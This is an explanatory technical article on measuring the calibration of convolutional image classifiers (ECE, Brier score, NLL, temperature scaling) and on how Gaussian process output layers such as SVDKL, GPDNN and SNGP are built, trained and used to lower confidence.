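# Gaussian process layers on convolutional networks and the calibration of image classifiers

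## What calibration is, how it is measured, and what a Gaussian process is

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, for instance 0.92 for cat, 0.05 for fox and 0.03 for dog. For much of the past decade and a half the standard tool for the job has been the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers in which small filters slide across the image and each layer works on the output of the one below it. Training adjusts the weights in the filters until the right labels receive high probability. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that sum to one:

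pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest probability is the network's prediction, and that largest probability is its confidence.

People who act on a classifier's predictions need its confidence to match how often it is right. A clinic might send every scan with a confidence below 90% to a radiologist and act on the rest, which is safe only if at least nine in ten of the predictions above 90% are right. Deep networks often fail to meet this standard. The usual criticism is that they are overconfident. For example, a network might assign 95% confidence to a set of predictions of which only 85% are right.

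A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. With the usual settings, its uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data. An ordinary softmax layer lacks this property, so several research groups have replaced a network's last layer or layers with a Gaussian process, hoping for better-calibrated probabilities. Whether calibration improved depends a good deal on how it is measured.

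### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence, 80% are right. With Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true class and P̂ for the confidence, the condition is

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so one image is not enough to tell whether 0.8 was the right confidence. A classifier is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower.

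A reliability diagram compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy. It groups the test images into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the confidence. The points for a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence, as marked in Valdenegro-Toro's university lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). One curve can pass through both regions. The diagram does not show how many images each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

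The condition above applies only to the top class. A stricter version requires every stated probability to be calibrated, including the small ones. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) give a medical example in which a system assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. The 10% matters to the patient, but top-class calibration doesn't cover it. Most research on image classifiers nonetheless measures calibration only for the top class.

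### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the reliability diagram down to one number. If n test images fall into bins B₁, B₂, …, and acc(Bₘ) and conf(Bₘ) are the accuracy and the average confidence in bin m, then

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of images in the bin. Suppose a test set has 100 images. The network gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95 and gets 51 right, which is an accuracy of 0.85. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.70 and gets 28 right, an accuracy of 0.70. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so

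ECE = (60/100) × 0.10 + (40/100) × 0 = 0.06.

Papers write this as 0.06 or 6%. The absolute value removes the direction of the error. A network with an accuracy of 1.00 on those 60 images and a stated confidence of 0.90 would be underconfident but have the same score of 0.06. Finding the direction requires the diagram, or the average confidence alongside the accuracy.

### The Brier score, negative log-likelihood and proper scoring rules

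Two other measures score each prediction separately, without bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, with the true class written as 1 and the others as 0. For a prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when the first class is the true one, it is

(0.7 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14.

Some papers report this sum, while others divide it by the number of classes, which here gives 0.047. With 100 classes the two conventions differ by a factor of 100, so readers need to know which one each paper uses before comparing Brier scores. Lower is better under both.

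Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true class. The prediction above scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36. If the model had given the true class 0.01, it would have scored 4.6. The score grows without limit as p approaches zero, whereas the Brier sum can't exceed 2, so a few confident mistakes can dominate a network's NLL while barely changing its Brier score. Most classifiers minimise NLL in training, where it is usually called cross-entropy.

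The Brier score and NLL are both strictly proper scoring rules. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines the term using ℓ(p, q), the expected loss of a forecast p when the label follows the probabilities q. A rule is proper if ℓ(q, q) ≤ ℓ(p, q) for all p and q, meaning that no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if only p = q reaches the minimum.

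ECE fails this test. With ten classes of equal size, a predictor that ignores the image and always outputs 0.1 for each class has a confidence of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.1, so its ECE is zero. The proper rules give it poor scores, with a Brier sum of 0.90 and an NLL of ln 10 (about 2.3) on every image. Its low accuracy would also reveal the problem, but accuracy doesn't help if we keep a good network's predicted classes and replace every confidence with the network's overall accuracy. The accuracy then stays the same and the ECE drops to zero, although the confidence no longer distinguishes a clear image from an unclear one. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) makes this point against the common practice of reporting only accuracy and ECE.

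What the proper rules measure becomes clearer when one splits them in two. Let C be the true class frequencies among all images that receive the same prediction f(X). The expected Brier score is then

E‖f(X) − C‖² + E Σᵢ Cᵢ(1 − Cᵢ).

The first term is the calibration error. The second is the refinement error, the uncertainty that would remain after replacing each stated probability with the matching true frequency. A classifier has low refinement error when its outputs separate the classes well.

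The 100 images from before show the split when we score only whether the top prediction is right. For the 60 images at 0.95, the squared error is 0.05² for each of the 51 correct predictions and 0.95² for each of the 9 wrong ones, an average of 0.1375. The calibration part is (0.95 − 0.85)² = 0.01 and the refinement part is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. For the 40 images at 0.70, the average error is 0.21, all of it refinement. The score over all 100 images is 0.1665, of which only 0.006 comes from miscalibration. Lowering the 0.95 to 0.85 would remove that 0.006 and leave the rest.

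A new method can therefore lower the Brier score or NLL either by producing better-calibrated probabilities or by telling the classes apart better, and the score alone does not show which. A Gaussian process layer that raises accuracy will usually lower NLL even if its confidence is no better calibrated than before. Berta and colleagues separate the two effects by fitting the best simple correction to the outputs after training. They take the drop in loss as the calibration error and the remaining loss as the refinement error. When they tracked both errors through the training of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small photographs in ten classes), the two reached their minima at different times.

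### What binning does to the number

Besides being improper, ECE is hard to estimate. The true calibration error depends on the accuracy at each exact confidence value, but hardly any two images share the same value, so researchers usually group predictions into bins. Binning biases the estimate in two opposite directions.

Binning hides calibration errors that cancel within a bin. For example, a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 might contain two equal groups of images, one with confidence 0.82 and accuracy 0.90, the other with confidence 0.88 and accuracy 0.80. Both groups are off by 0.08, but the bin's average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85, so its gap is zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that the binned error can never exceed the true error. They also measured the effect on a VGG16, an older convolutional network, which they had recalibrated on ImageNet, the standard collection of over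 a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With the usual 15 bins the error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

Small samples bias ECE in the other direction, upward. A bin of 100 images from a perfectly calibrated classifier with accuracy 0.9 will rarely contain exactly 90 correct predictions. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, so the bin will show a gap of about 0.024 on average, even though the true gap is zero. More bins mean fewer images in each and a larger spurious gap. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) showed in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this bias is smaller for more accurate models. In one family of networks, they found a nearly linear relation between ECE and classification error, and whether the line sloped up or down depended on the number of bins.

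That is a problem when comparing two methods with slightly different accuracy. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) concludes that ECE cannot properly evaluate recalibration methods at all, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) proposes that the E should stand for "estimated" instead of "expected". In *JUCAL* (2026), which compares ways to calibrate groups of networks, one method came second on every other metric but close to last on ECE. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) notes that ECE is still widely used, perhaps because it is so easy to grasp. Some recent work has moved it out of the main results. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026), for example, reports accuracy, NLL and the Brier score in the main text and puts ECE in an appendix.

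ECE still has some use despite these limitations. A value of 0.15 indicates a real problem under any binning. But if two methods differ in accuracy by a percentage point, ECEs of 0.012 and 0.018 on 10,000 test images are very weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

### Guo et al. (2017) and temperature scaling

Modern concern with calibration dates largely from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). Earlier work had found that small neural networks gave good probabilities. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet, whose connections let signals skip layers so that very deep networks can be trained. They trained both on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence roughly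 matched its accuracy.

They then varied one factor at a time on CIFAR-100. Deepening a ResNet with 64 filters per layer raised its ECE substantially, as did widening a 14-layer ResNet. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved the calibration of the 110-layer ResNet, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Designers at the time had been using less and less weight decay because it did not seem necessary for accuracy.

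Guo and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can only reduce NLL on those images by pushing the probabilities closer to 1, and a network with more capacity can push them further. This can overfit the probabilities, making them worse on test images even as classification improves. In one CIFAR-100 run, the test NLL rose during the later part of training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They did not claim that the trends in architecture were causal, which is fair because they varied depth and width on only one type of network and one dataset.

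The remedy they recommended has a single parameter. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

For the logits (4, 2, 1), the plain softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With T = 2 they become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and with T = 0.5 they become 0.98, 0.02 and less than 0.01. A temperature above one softens the output and a temperature below one sharpens it. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy does too. To choose T, one freezes the trained network and picks the value with the lowest NLL on labelled images not used in training. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is a convex problem in 1/T, with a unique solution as long as the network gets at least one of those images wrong. It also traces the idea back to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958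 used the same parameter to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated.

Here are some of the ECE values that Guo and colleagues measured with 15 bins, before and after scaling:

| Dataset | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.83% |
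| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.44% | 0.17% |

More flexible corrections did no better on the image datasets. Matrix scaling, which fits a full linear map from logits to logits, has about ten thousand parameters on CIFAR-100. It overfitted the held-out images and left the 110-layer ResNet with a calibration error of 25.49%, worse than with no correction. Vector scaling, with a separate factor for each class, fitted nearly equal factors, which amounts to a single temperature. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration was essentially one-dimensional, with the networks too confident by a roughly constant factor.

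The ECE figures after scaling are probably somewhat too low, given what Kumar and colleagues found about 15 bins. Even so, temperature scaling takes a fraction of a second and cuts ECE by a factor of ten in the worst case above. A Gaussian process layer takes much more work, and to justify it the layer has to beat a network with a fitted temperature, not just the raw softmax. Temperature scaling is limited, though, because it applies the same T to every image, familiar or strange, and assumes that the images used for fitting come from the same source as the images met later.

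### Are newer classifiers still overconfident?

Many image classifiers are not overconfident, and some are underconfident. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families, mostly on ImageNet and altered versions of it. The best calibrated included the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with the attention mechanism used in language models, and MLP-Mixer, which also uses no convolutions. BiT, a ResNet first trained on very large image collections, was also well calibrated. Within a family, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images, as Guo and colleagues' results would suggest, but better calibrated on corrupted images.

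Minderer and colleagues looked for the cause of the calibration gap between model families by elimination. Training BiT on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images before the final training on ImageNet made practically no difference after temperature scaling. The smallest version had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. Model size did not explain the gap either, and they took this to suggest that architecture was the cause. However, published model families also differ in training length, augmentation and regularisation, which weakens that inference.

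Later results on convolutional networks support this doubt. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six public models on ImageNet, including ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network with a modern training recipe. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, much higher than the 0.038 of a Vision Transformer with 81.8% accuracy. Reliability diagrams showed that ConvNeXt was underconfident. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. The study did not separate the possible causes, which include pre-training, augmentation and regularisation.

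Smaller studies from 2026 report the same direction on medical images:

- In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), the fitted temperatures all lay between 0.58 and 0.68, and a temperature below one means that the raw network was underconfident. These networks had trained with label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the true class by something a little lower, so the result is not a surprise.
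- *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction for Architecture-Agnostic Brain Tumor* (2026) has an average temperature of 0.62 for a Vision Transformer and a 50-layer ResNet. Scaling cut the ResNet's ECE from 0.072 to 0.016.
- For chest X-rays, a ResNet and a DenseNet in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) needed temperatures between 0.746 and 0.820.

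Image classifiers can still be overconfident. Berta and colleagues point out that single-pass training on huge datasets tends to give good calibration, while training repeatedly on the same data, as researchers do with CIFAR or when adapting a model to a new task, still tends to harm it. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained a 101-layer ResNet from scratch on CIFAR in 2026 and also had calibration error to remove. The training recipe seems to matter at least as much as the type of network. This matters for Gaussian process layers because a method that works by lowering confidence helps an overconfident network but harms an underconfident one. A gain on a 2017-style ResNet may therefore not carry over to a ConvNeXt.

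Under distribution shift, test images differ systematically from the training images, which tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the older models in Hekler and colleagues' study became worse calibrated, with ECE rising by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer ones had been underconfident, so the shift improved their ECE by 0.022 to 0.037. A temperature fitted on ordinary images can make calibration worse on shifted ones. For EVA, one of the newer transformers, scaling raised ECE by 0.034 at the highest level of image corruption. In the chest X-ray study, the temperature fitted on one hospital's images did not consistently improve ECE on another's, and it raised the confidence of wrong predictions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns models for satellite images, one group of networks had an average ECE of 0.400 under moderate cloud cover,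 and 0.403 after temperature scaling.

### The Gaussian process

A single number applied to all images cannot lower confidence only on the unusual ones. To do that, the model needs some measure of how far an image lies from the training data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work that attributes overconfidence far from the training data to the network's own components. Rectified linear units, the usual nonlinearity, make the network a piecewise linear function. Along a straight line away from the training data, the logits eventually grow in proportion to the distance, so the softmax typically approaches 1 for some class where there is no evidence for any class.

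A Gaussian process behaves differently. An ordinary Gaussian distribution describes one uncertain number by a mean and a variance. A Gaussian process describes an uncertain function f: for any finite list of inputs, the values of f at those inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, usually zero everywhere, and a kernel fix the whole thing. The kernel k(a, b) gives the covariance between f(a) and f(b), in other words how much knowing the function at one input helps to pin it down at the other. The most common choice is the radial basis function kernel,

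k(a, b) = s² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ℓ²).

The covariance between the values of f at two inputs depends only on the distance between the inputs. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance, and s² is the variance of f at any input.

Before any data arrive, this distribution is the prior: all functions that vary smoothly on the scale ℓ, centred on zero. Now suppose there are n training inputs with measured outputs y, each with noise of variance σ². Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between the training inputs, I the identity matrix, and c the list of n kernel values between the training inputs and a new input x. Conditioning the prior on the data yields the posterior, which at x is again Gaussian, with

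mean = cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c.

The mean is a weighted sum of the training outputs, with more weight on nearby points. The variance is the prior variance minus a term for what the data have taught about f at x. As x moves away from every training input, all the entries of c shrink towards zero under the radial basis function kernel. The subtracted term vanishes, the variance climbs back to s², and the mean returns to zero. With one training point, an output of 1, s² = 1, ℓ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the numbers are:

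| Distance from the training point | Kernel value | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The rise in variance is a property of the kernel, not of all Gaussian processes. With a periodic kernel, the variance would fall again at every repetition of the pattern, however far from the data.

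For classification, a Gaussian process model uses a separate function for each class's logit and passes the logits through the softmax. Labels are not Gaussian, so the exact formulas no longer apply and the posterior has to be approximated. The final prediction averages the softmax over the uncertain logits, so variance lowers confidence. With two classes, a logit of exactly 2 gives a probability of 0.88, while a logit with mean 2 and variance 4 gives an average probability of about 0.78. Far from the data, where the mean is zero, the average probability is 0.5.

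The outputs y do not appear in the variance formula, so the variance depends on where the training inputs lie but not on whether their labels agree. A Gaussian process therefore addresses overconfidence on unfamiliar images much more directly than the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues measured on test images from the same source as the training set. Whether it helps with the latter depends on the mean, the kernel's parameters and how training sets them.

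The distance between pixel values can be a poor measure of how different two pictures are. Shifting a photograph of a cat sideways by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values, but the cat is the same. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) note in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that a Gaussian process acting directly on such high-dimensional inputs tends to generalise poorly, because the common kernels do not adapt to the structure in the data. For this reason, the Gaussian process can instead be given the features that a convolutional network has learned.

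Gaussian process layers are usually compared with two other methods for improving uncertainty estimates. Monte Carlo dropout removes random units from the network at test time and averages the predictions over many such removals, which its inventors interpret as approximate Bayesian inference over the weights. A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions. Both methods multiply the computation for each image, and Liu and colleagues add that if all the members of an ensemble are confidently wrong on the same inputs, their average will be too.

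## How a Gaussian process layer is attached to a convolutional network

A Gaussian process layer replaces the last layer of a convolutional network. The remaining layers still turn pixels into features, which the Gaussian process takes as input. It outputs a mean and a variance for each class, whereas an ordinary last layer outputs a single logit per class.

### One image through the model

Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, built a hybrid for CIFAR-10 called a GPDNN. A 40-layer convolutional network (a DenseNet) reduces each image from 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) to 25 features. Ten Gaussian processes, one per class, take these features as input, and each returns a Gaussian distribution over its class's logit. A final function turns the ten Gaussians into ten probabilities.

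Write g(x) for the features of image x. The Gaussian process compares two images through

k(g(x), g(x′)) = s² exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2ℓ²),

which is the radial basis function kernel applied to features instead of pixels. This is a deep kernel. With ℓ = 1, two cat photographs whose features lie 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.88, however much their pixels differ. A cat and a lorry whose features lie 3 apart have a correlation of 0.01. The network's weights help to determine these distances, so they count as parameters of the kernel, alongside s and ℓ. Training them together with the Gaussian process is called deep kernel learning.

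*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) traces the idea to 2007, when Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Geoffrey Hinton put a Gaussian process on top of a deep belief network, an early kind of deep network that learned its features without labels. Versions that could handle large sets of labelled images followed in 2016 and 2017.

### Why the exact calculation fails

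Computing the exact posterior requires inverting an n × n matrix, where n is the number of training images, and the computation grows with the cube of n. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and fills about 20 gigabytes. Modern hardware can invert it once, but training changes the features at every step, and each change requires a new matrix. ImageNet has about 26 times as many images, so its matrix is about 650 times as large and takes about 17,000 times as much computation to invert. Bradshaw and colleagues put the practical limit for an ordinary Gaussian process at a few thousand data points.

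The usual training objective adds to the problem. A Gaussian process learns its kernel by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of all the training labels after averaging over the functions in the prior. This probability depends on all the images jointly, so it lacks the separate term for each image that lets a network train on small batches.

Class labels cause a separate problem because their likelihood is not Gaussian. A label such as "cat" makes a very negative cat logit implausible but leaves large positive ones almost equally plausible. Multiplying this likelihood by a Gaussian prior gives a posterior that is not Gaussian and has no closed form. Most work on image classifiers uses one of two approximations, each of which solves both problems at once.

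### Inducing points and variational inference

One approximation replaces the training images with a small set of m summary points in feature space, called inducing points. The vector u holds the function's values at these points. The model approximates the posterior of u with a Gaussian that has mean a and covariance S, and training adjusts a, S and the positions of the points.

Predictions use only the inducing points. Let K be the m × m table of kernel values between them and c the list of kernel values between them and a new image. The logit then has

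mean = cᵀ K⁻¹ a

variance = k(x, x) − cᵀ K⁻¹ (K − S) K⁻¹ c.

If the model has learned nothing from training, S equals K and the variance stays at its prior value. As S shrinks, the variance falls for images whose features lie near the inducing points. With 100 inducing points, the largest matrix to invert is 100 × 100, regardless of the number of training images.

Variational inference sets a and S by maximising

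Σᵢ E[log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ))] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)).

The first part is the expected log-probability of each training label over the uncertain logits, summed over images, which allows training in batches. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fitted distribution q(u) is from the prior p(u). The whole expression never exceeds the log marginal likelihood, so it can be used in place of that likelihood. The expression works with any likelihood, including one for class labels, and gradients flow through it to the kernel and the network's weights.

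*Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2016) describes a design known as SVDKL, in which the network produces one top-level feature per class and each feature gets its own Gaussian process. A matrix mixes the outputs of these processes into logits, which then pass through a softmax. Because each process has a one-dimensional input, its inducing points can sit on a regular grid, which requires much less computation. In a test on flight delays with 70 inducing points, one evaluation of the objective and its gradients took 0.39 seconds, compared with 0.27 seconds for the network alone.

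Applying each Gaussian process to a single feature reduces computation but limits the uncertainty estimates. If an image's features are individually ordinary but never occurred together in training, their unusual combination does not increase the uncertainty of any process.

GPDNN avoids this restriction by giving each Gaussian process the whole feature vector, which takes more computation per inducing point, so Bradshaw and colleagues used only 80 to 100 points. They also replaced the softmax with the robustmax, which gives probability 1 − β to the class with the highest logit and divides β among the others. With their usual β of 0.001, the confidence is always 0.999 if the logits are known exactly. Confidence falls below that only when the logits' variance leaves a chance that another class has the highest logit. For example, if two classes' logits differ by 4 on average and that difference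 has a variance of 10, the class with the higher average logit has the higher actual logit with probability 0.90.

The constant β guarantees every class a probability of at least about 0.0001, which caps the negative log-likelihood of any one image at 9.1. In some CIFAR-10 experiments, Bradshaw and colleagues learned β during training and got about 0.04, which limited the confidence of every prediction to about 0.96, regardless of the image's distance from the training data.

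### Random features and the Laplace approximation

The other approximation turns the Gaussian process into a linear model. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) used it for a method called spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP also constrains the network's weights, but its output layer can be used without this constraint.

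The layer passes the features h = g(x) through D random cosine functions:

φ(x) = √(2/D) × cos(−Wh + b).

The entries of W are random draws from a standard Gaussian, those of b are random angles between 0 and 2π, and both stay fixed during training. The dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′) approximates the radial basis function kernel with s = ℓ = 1. This follows from applying the identity 2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B) to the values of each random function at the two inputs. The random angle b makes the second term average to zero. The first term depends only on the difference between the two feature vectors, and averaging it over W gives the kernel, exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). With D = 1,024, the number Liu and colleagues used, the typical error in a kernel value is at most about 0.03.

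Each logit is now φ(x)ᵀβ, a weighted sum of 1,024 numbers, where β is a list of learnable weights with a standard Gaussian prior. An infinite-dimensional function has become an ordinary Bayesian linear model, and its posterior can be approximated in three steps:

1. Train the network and β by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss plus half the squared length of β. The penalty stands for the prior, so the result is the most probable β given the features.
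2. Put a Gaussian around that value. This is the Laplace approximation, and it takes the covariance from the curvature of the log-posterior at its peak. A sharp peak means small uncertainty.
3. Add up the inverse covariance, called the precision, during the last pass through the training data. For class k it is

   Precisionₖ = I + Σᵢ pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ,

   where pᵢₖ is the probability that the model gives class k for training image i.

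Each batch adds its own terms to the sum, so the images don't all have to be in memory at once. After the last batch, inverting one 1,024 × 1,024 matrix per class gives the covariance Σₖ. For a new image x, the logit for class k has mean φ(x)ᵀβₖ and variance φ(x)ᵀΣₖφ(x). The network runs once per image, as it would without the Gaussian process.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a training image at probability 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. If 5,000 training images of one class have nearly identical features and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, the variance there is about 0.02 by the formula, against a prior value of 1. At a probability of 0.9999, the variance is 0.67. A network that has pushed its training probabilities very close to 1, as the overfitted networks of Guo and colleagues did, can therefore leave the variance high even in the middle of its training data,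 so the variance separates familiar images from strange ones less well.

The two approximations also behave differently between data points. Liu and colleagues (2022) compared both with an exact Gaussian process in a one-dimensional regression test. The random-feature version returned to the prior away from the data, with some periodic ripples from the cosines. The inducing-point version's predictions depended on where its points lay and did not return to the prior, though they say a more modern inducing-point method might not have this fault. One toy dataset is also weak evidence about 25-dimensional features.

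In the variational designs, the training loss averages over uncertain logits, so the variance influences what the network learns. In SNGP, gradient descent uses only the mean logits, and the variance is computed at the end of training.

### Three ways to train

A Gaussian process layer can go on top of a finished network, on top of a partly finished one, or on an untrained one:

- **Freeze.** Train the network with a softmax, fix its weights, and fit only the Gaussian process to its features. The distances between images cannot change any more, and the fit involves few parameters.
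- **Pretrain, then tune.** Train the network with a softmax, attach the Gaussian process, and continue training both together. Wilson and colleagues trained SVDKL this way.
- **Train everything together.** Start from random weights with the Gaussian process already in place.

Wilson and colleagues compared the two methods that start from a pretrained network. On CIFAR-10, their plain convolutional network had an accuracy of 75.9%. Adding a Gaussian process to the frozen network raised this to 76.3%, and tuning the network and the Gaussian process jointly raised it to 77.0%. These gains are small, and the network was weak even for 2016, but joint tuning also did better on their other image datasets.

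Bradshaw and colleagues trained small hybrid networks from scratch on MNIST's handwritten digits and a medium-sized one on CIFAR-10, but they could not train their 40-layer DenseNet hybrid from random weights. Instead, they trained the DenseNet with a softmax for 225 or 300 passes through the data, then replaced the softmax with the Gaussian process and continued to 500 passes. SNGP is easier to train from scratch because its loss is nearly the same as an ordinary network's.

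There is no agreed best choice between freezing the convolutional network and training it jointly with the Gaussian process layer. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, write that it depends on the architecture, the application and many other variables. The choice matters for any test of calibration because joint training changes the features and the output layer at once, whereas with a frozen network a change in confidence can be attributed to the new layer.

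### A Gaussian process with convolutions and no network

Convolution can also go into the kernel itself. van der Wilk, Rasmussen and Hensman (2017), in *Convolutional Gaussian Processes*, did this without any network. They put a Gaussian process prior on a function that scores one small patch of an image, and the score of the whole image is the sum over its patches:

f(x) = Σₚ g(x⁽ᵖ⁾).

Here g is the patch function and x⁽ᵖ⁾ is patch number p. A sum of Gaussian values is Gaussian, so f is a Gaussian process too. Its kernel compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other. A 28 × 28 digit has 576 patches of 5 × 5 pixels, so comparing two digits takes about 330,000 evaluations. To avoid most of these evaluations, van der Wilk and colleagues used patches instead of whole images as the inducing points.

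Giving every patch position the same weight made the model too rigid. Its error on MNIST was 2.08%, compared with 1.90% for an ordinary radial basis function kernel on pixels. Learning a weight for each position reduced the error to 1.22%, and adding a small radial basis function term reduced it to 1.17%. On CIFAR-10, the best version misclassified 35.4% of the test images, which was better than the ordinary kernel's 48.6% but much worse than the 24% of the plain network that Wilson and colleagues had used the year before.

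A convolutional Gaussian process has hundreds of kernel parameters, mostly patch weights, whereas a deep kernel has as many as the network has weights. Having fewer parameters leaves the marginal likelihood less room to overfit, but the model is less accurate because it has no stack of learned features. *Bayesian Image Classification with Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes* (2019) stacks several such layers to recover some depth. *A Framework for Interdomain and Multioutput Gaussian Processes* (2020) points to an exact correspondence between these models and convolutional networks in a particular infinite limit. However, a convolutional Gaussian process is not a layer on a network, and we cannot infer from its results how such a layer affects calibration.

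### How variance lowers confidence

The model still has to average the softmax over the uncertain logits. One way is to draw random logits, apply the softmax to each and average the results. Only the last step needs repeating, so this is cheap. The alternative is the mean-field formula,

p = softmax( logit / √(1 + (π/8) × variance) ).

The number π/8 comes from the two-class case, where the softmax reduces to the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The average of a sigmoid over a Gaussian has no closed form, but the average of the cumulative Gaussian curve Φ does, so Φ(√(π/8) z) replaces the sigmoid. The two curves have the same slope at z = 0 and stay close elsewhere. Averaging Φ over the Gaussian and changing back to a sigmoid gives the square root in the formula. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) uses the same substitution for the last layer of a Bayesian network.

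A two-class model with a mean logit of 4 and zero variance has a confidence of 0.98. With a variance of 10, dividing by the square root, 2.22, shrinks the logit to 1.80 and lowers the confidence to 0.858. Numerical integration gives 0.865, so the approximation is good here.

With more than two classes, the formula needs further approximations. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) rewrites the softmax in terms of the sigmoid of each pairwise difference between logits, moves the average inside that expression, replaces every rival logit by its mean, and applies the two-class result to each pair. Ignoring the rivals' variance can make the confidence too high. For example, if two independent logits differ by 4 on average and each has a variance of 10, their difference has a variance of 20, and the confidence should be about 0.79, not 0.86. *Mean-Field Approximation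 to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) includes a variant that uses the variance of the difference. Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that sampling and the simple formula performed similarly in their experiments. According to Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the closed formula is the default for this family of methods.

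The formula has the same form as temperature scaling, with

T = √(1 + (π/8) × variance).

If the variance is the same for every image and class, T is a single number and the Gaussian process layer does the same thing as temperature scaling. A variance of 10 everywhere gives a temperature of 2.22 everywhere. The layer can do more than a fitted temperature only if the variance differs between images. Because the variance cannot be negative, T is never below 1. T can therefore soften an overconfident network but cannot sharpen an underconfident one, such as ConvNeXt or the brain-scan networks that needed temperatures near 0.6. Any sharpening has to come from the mean logits.

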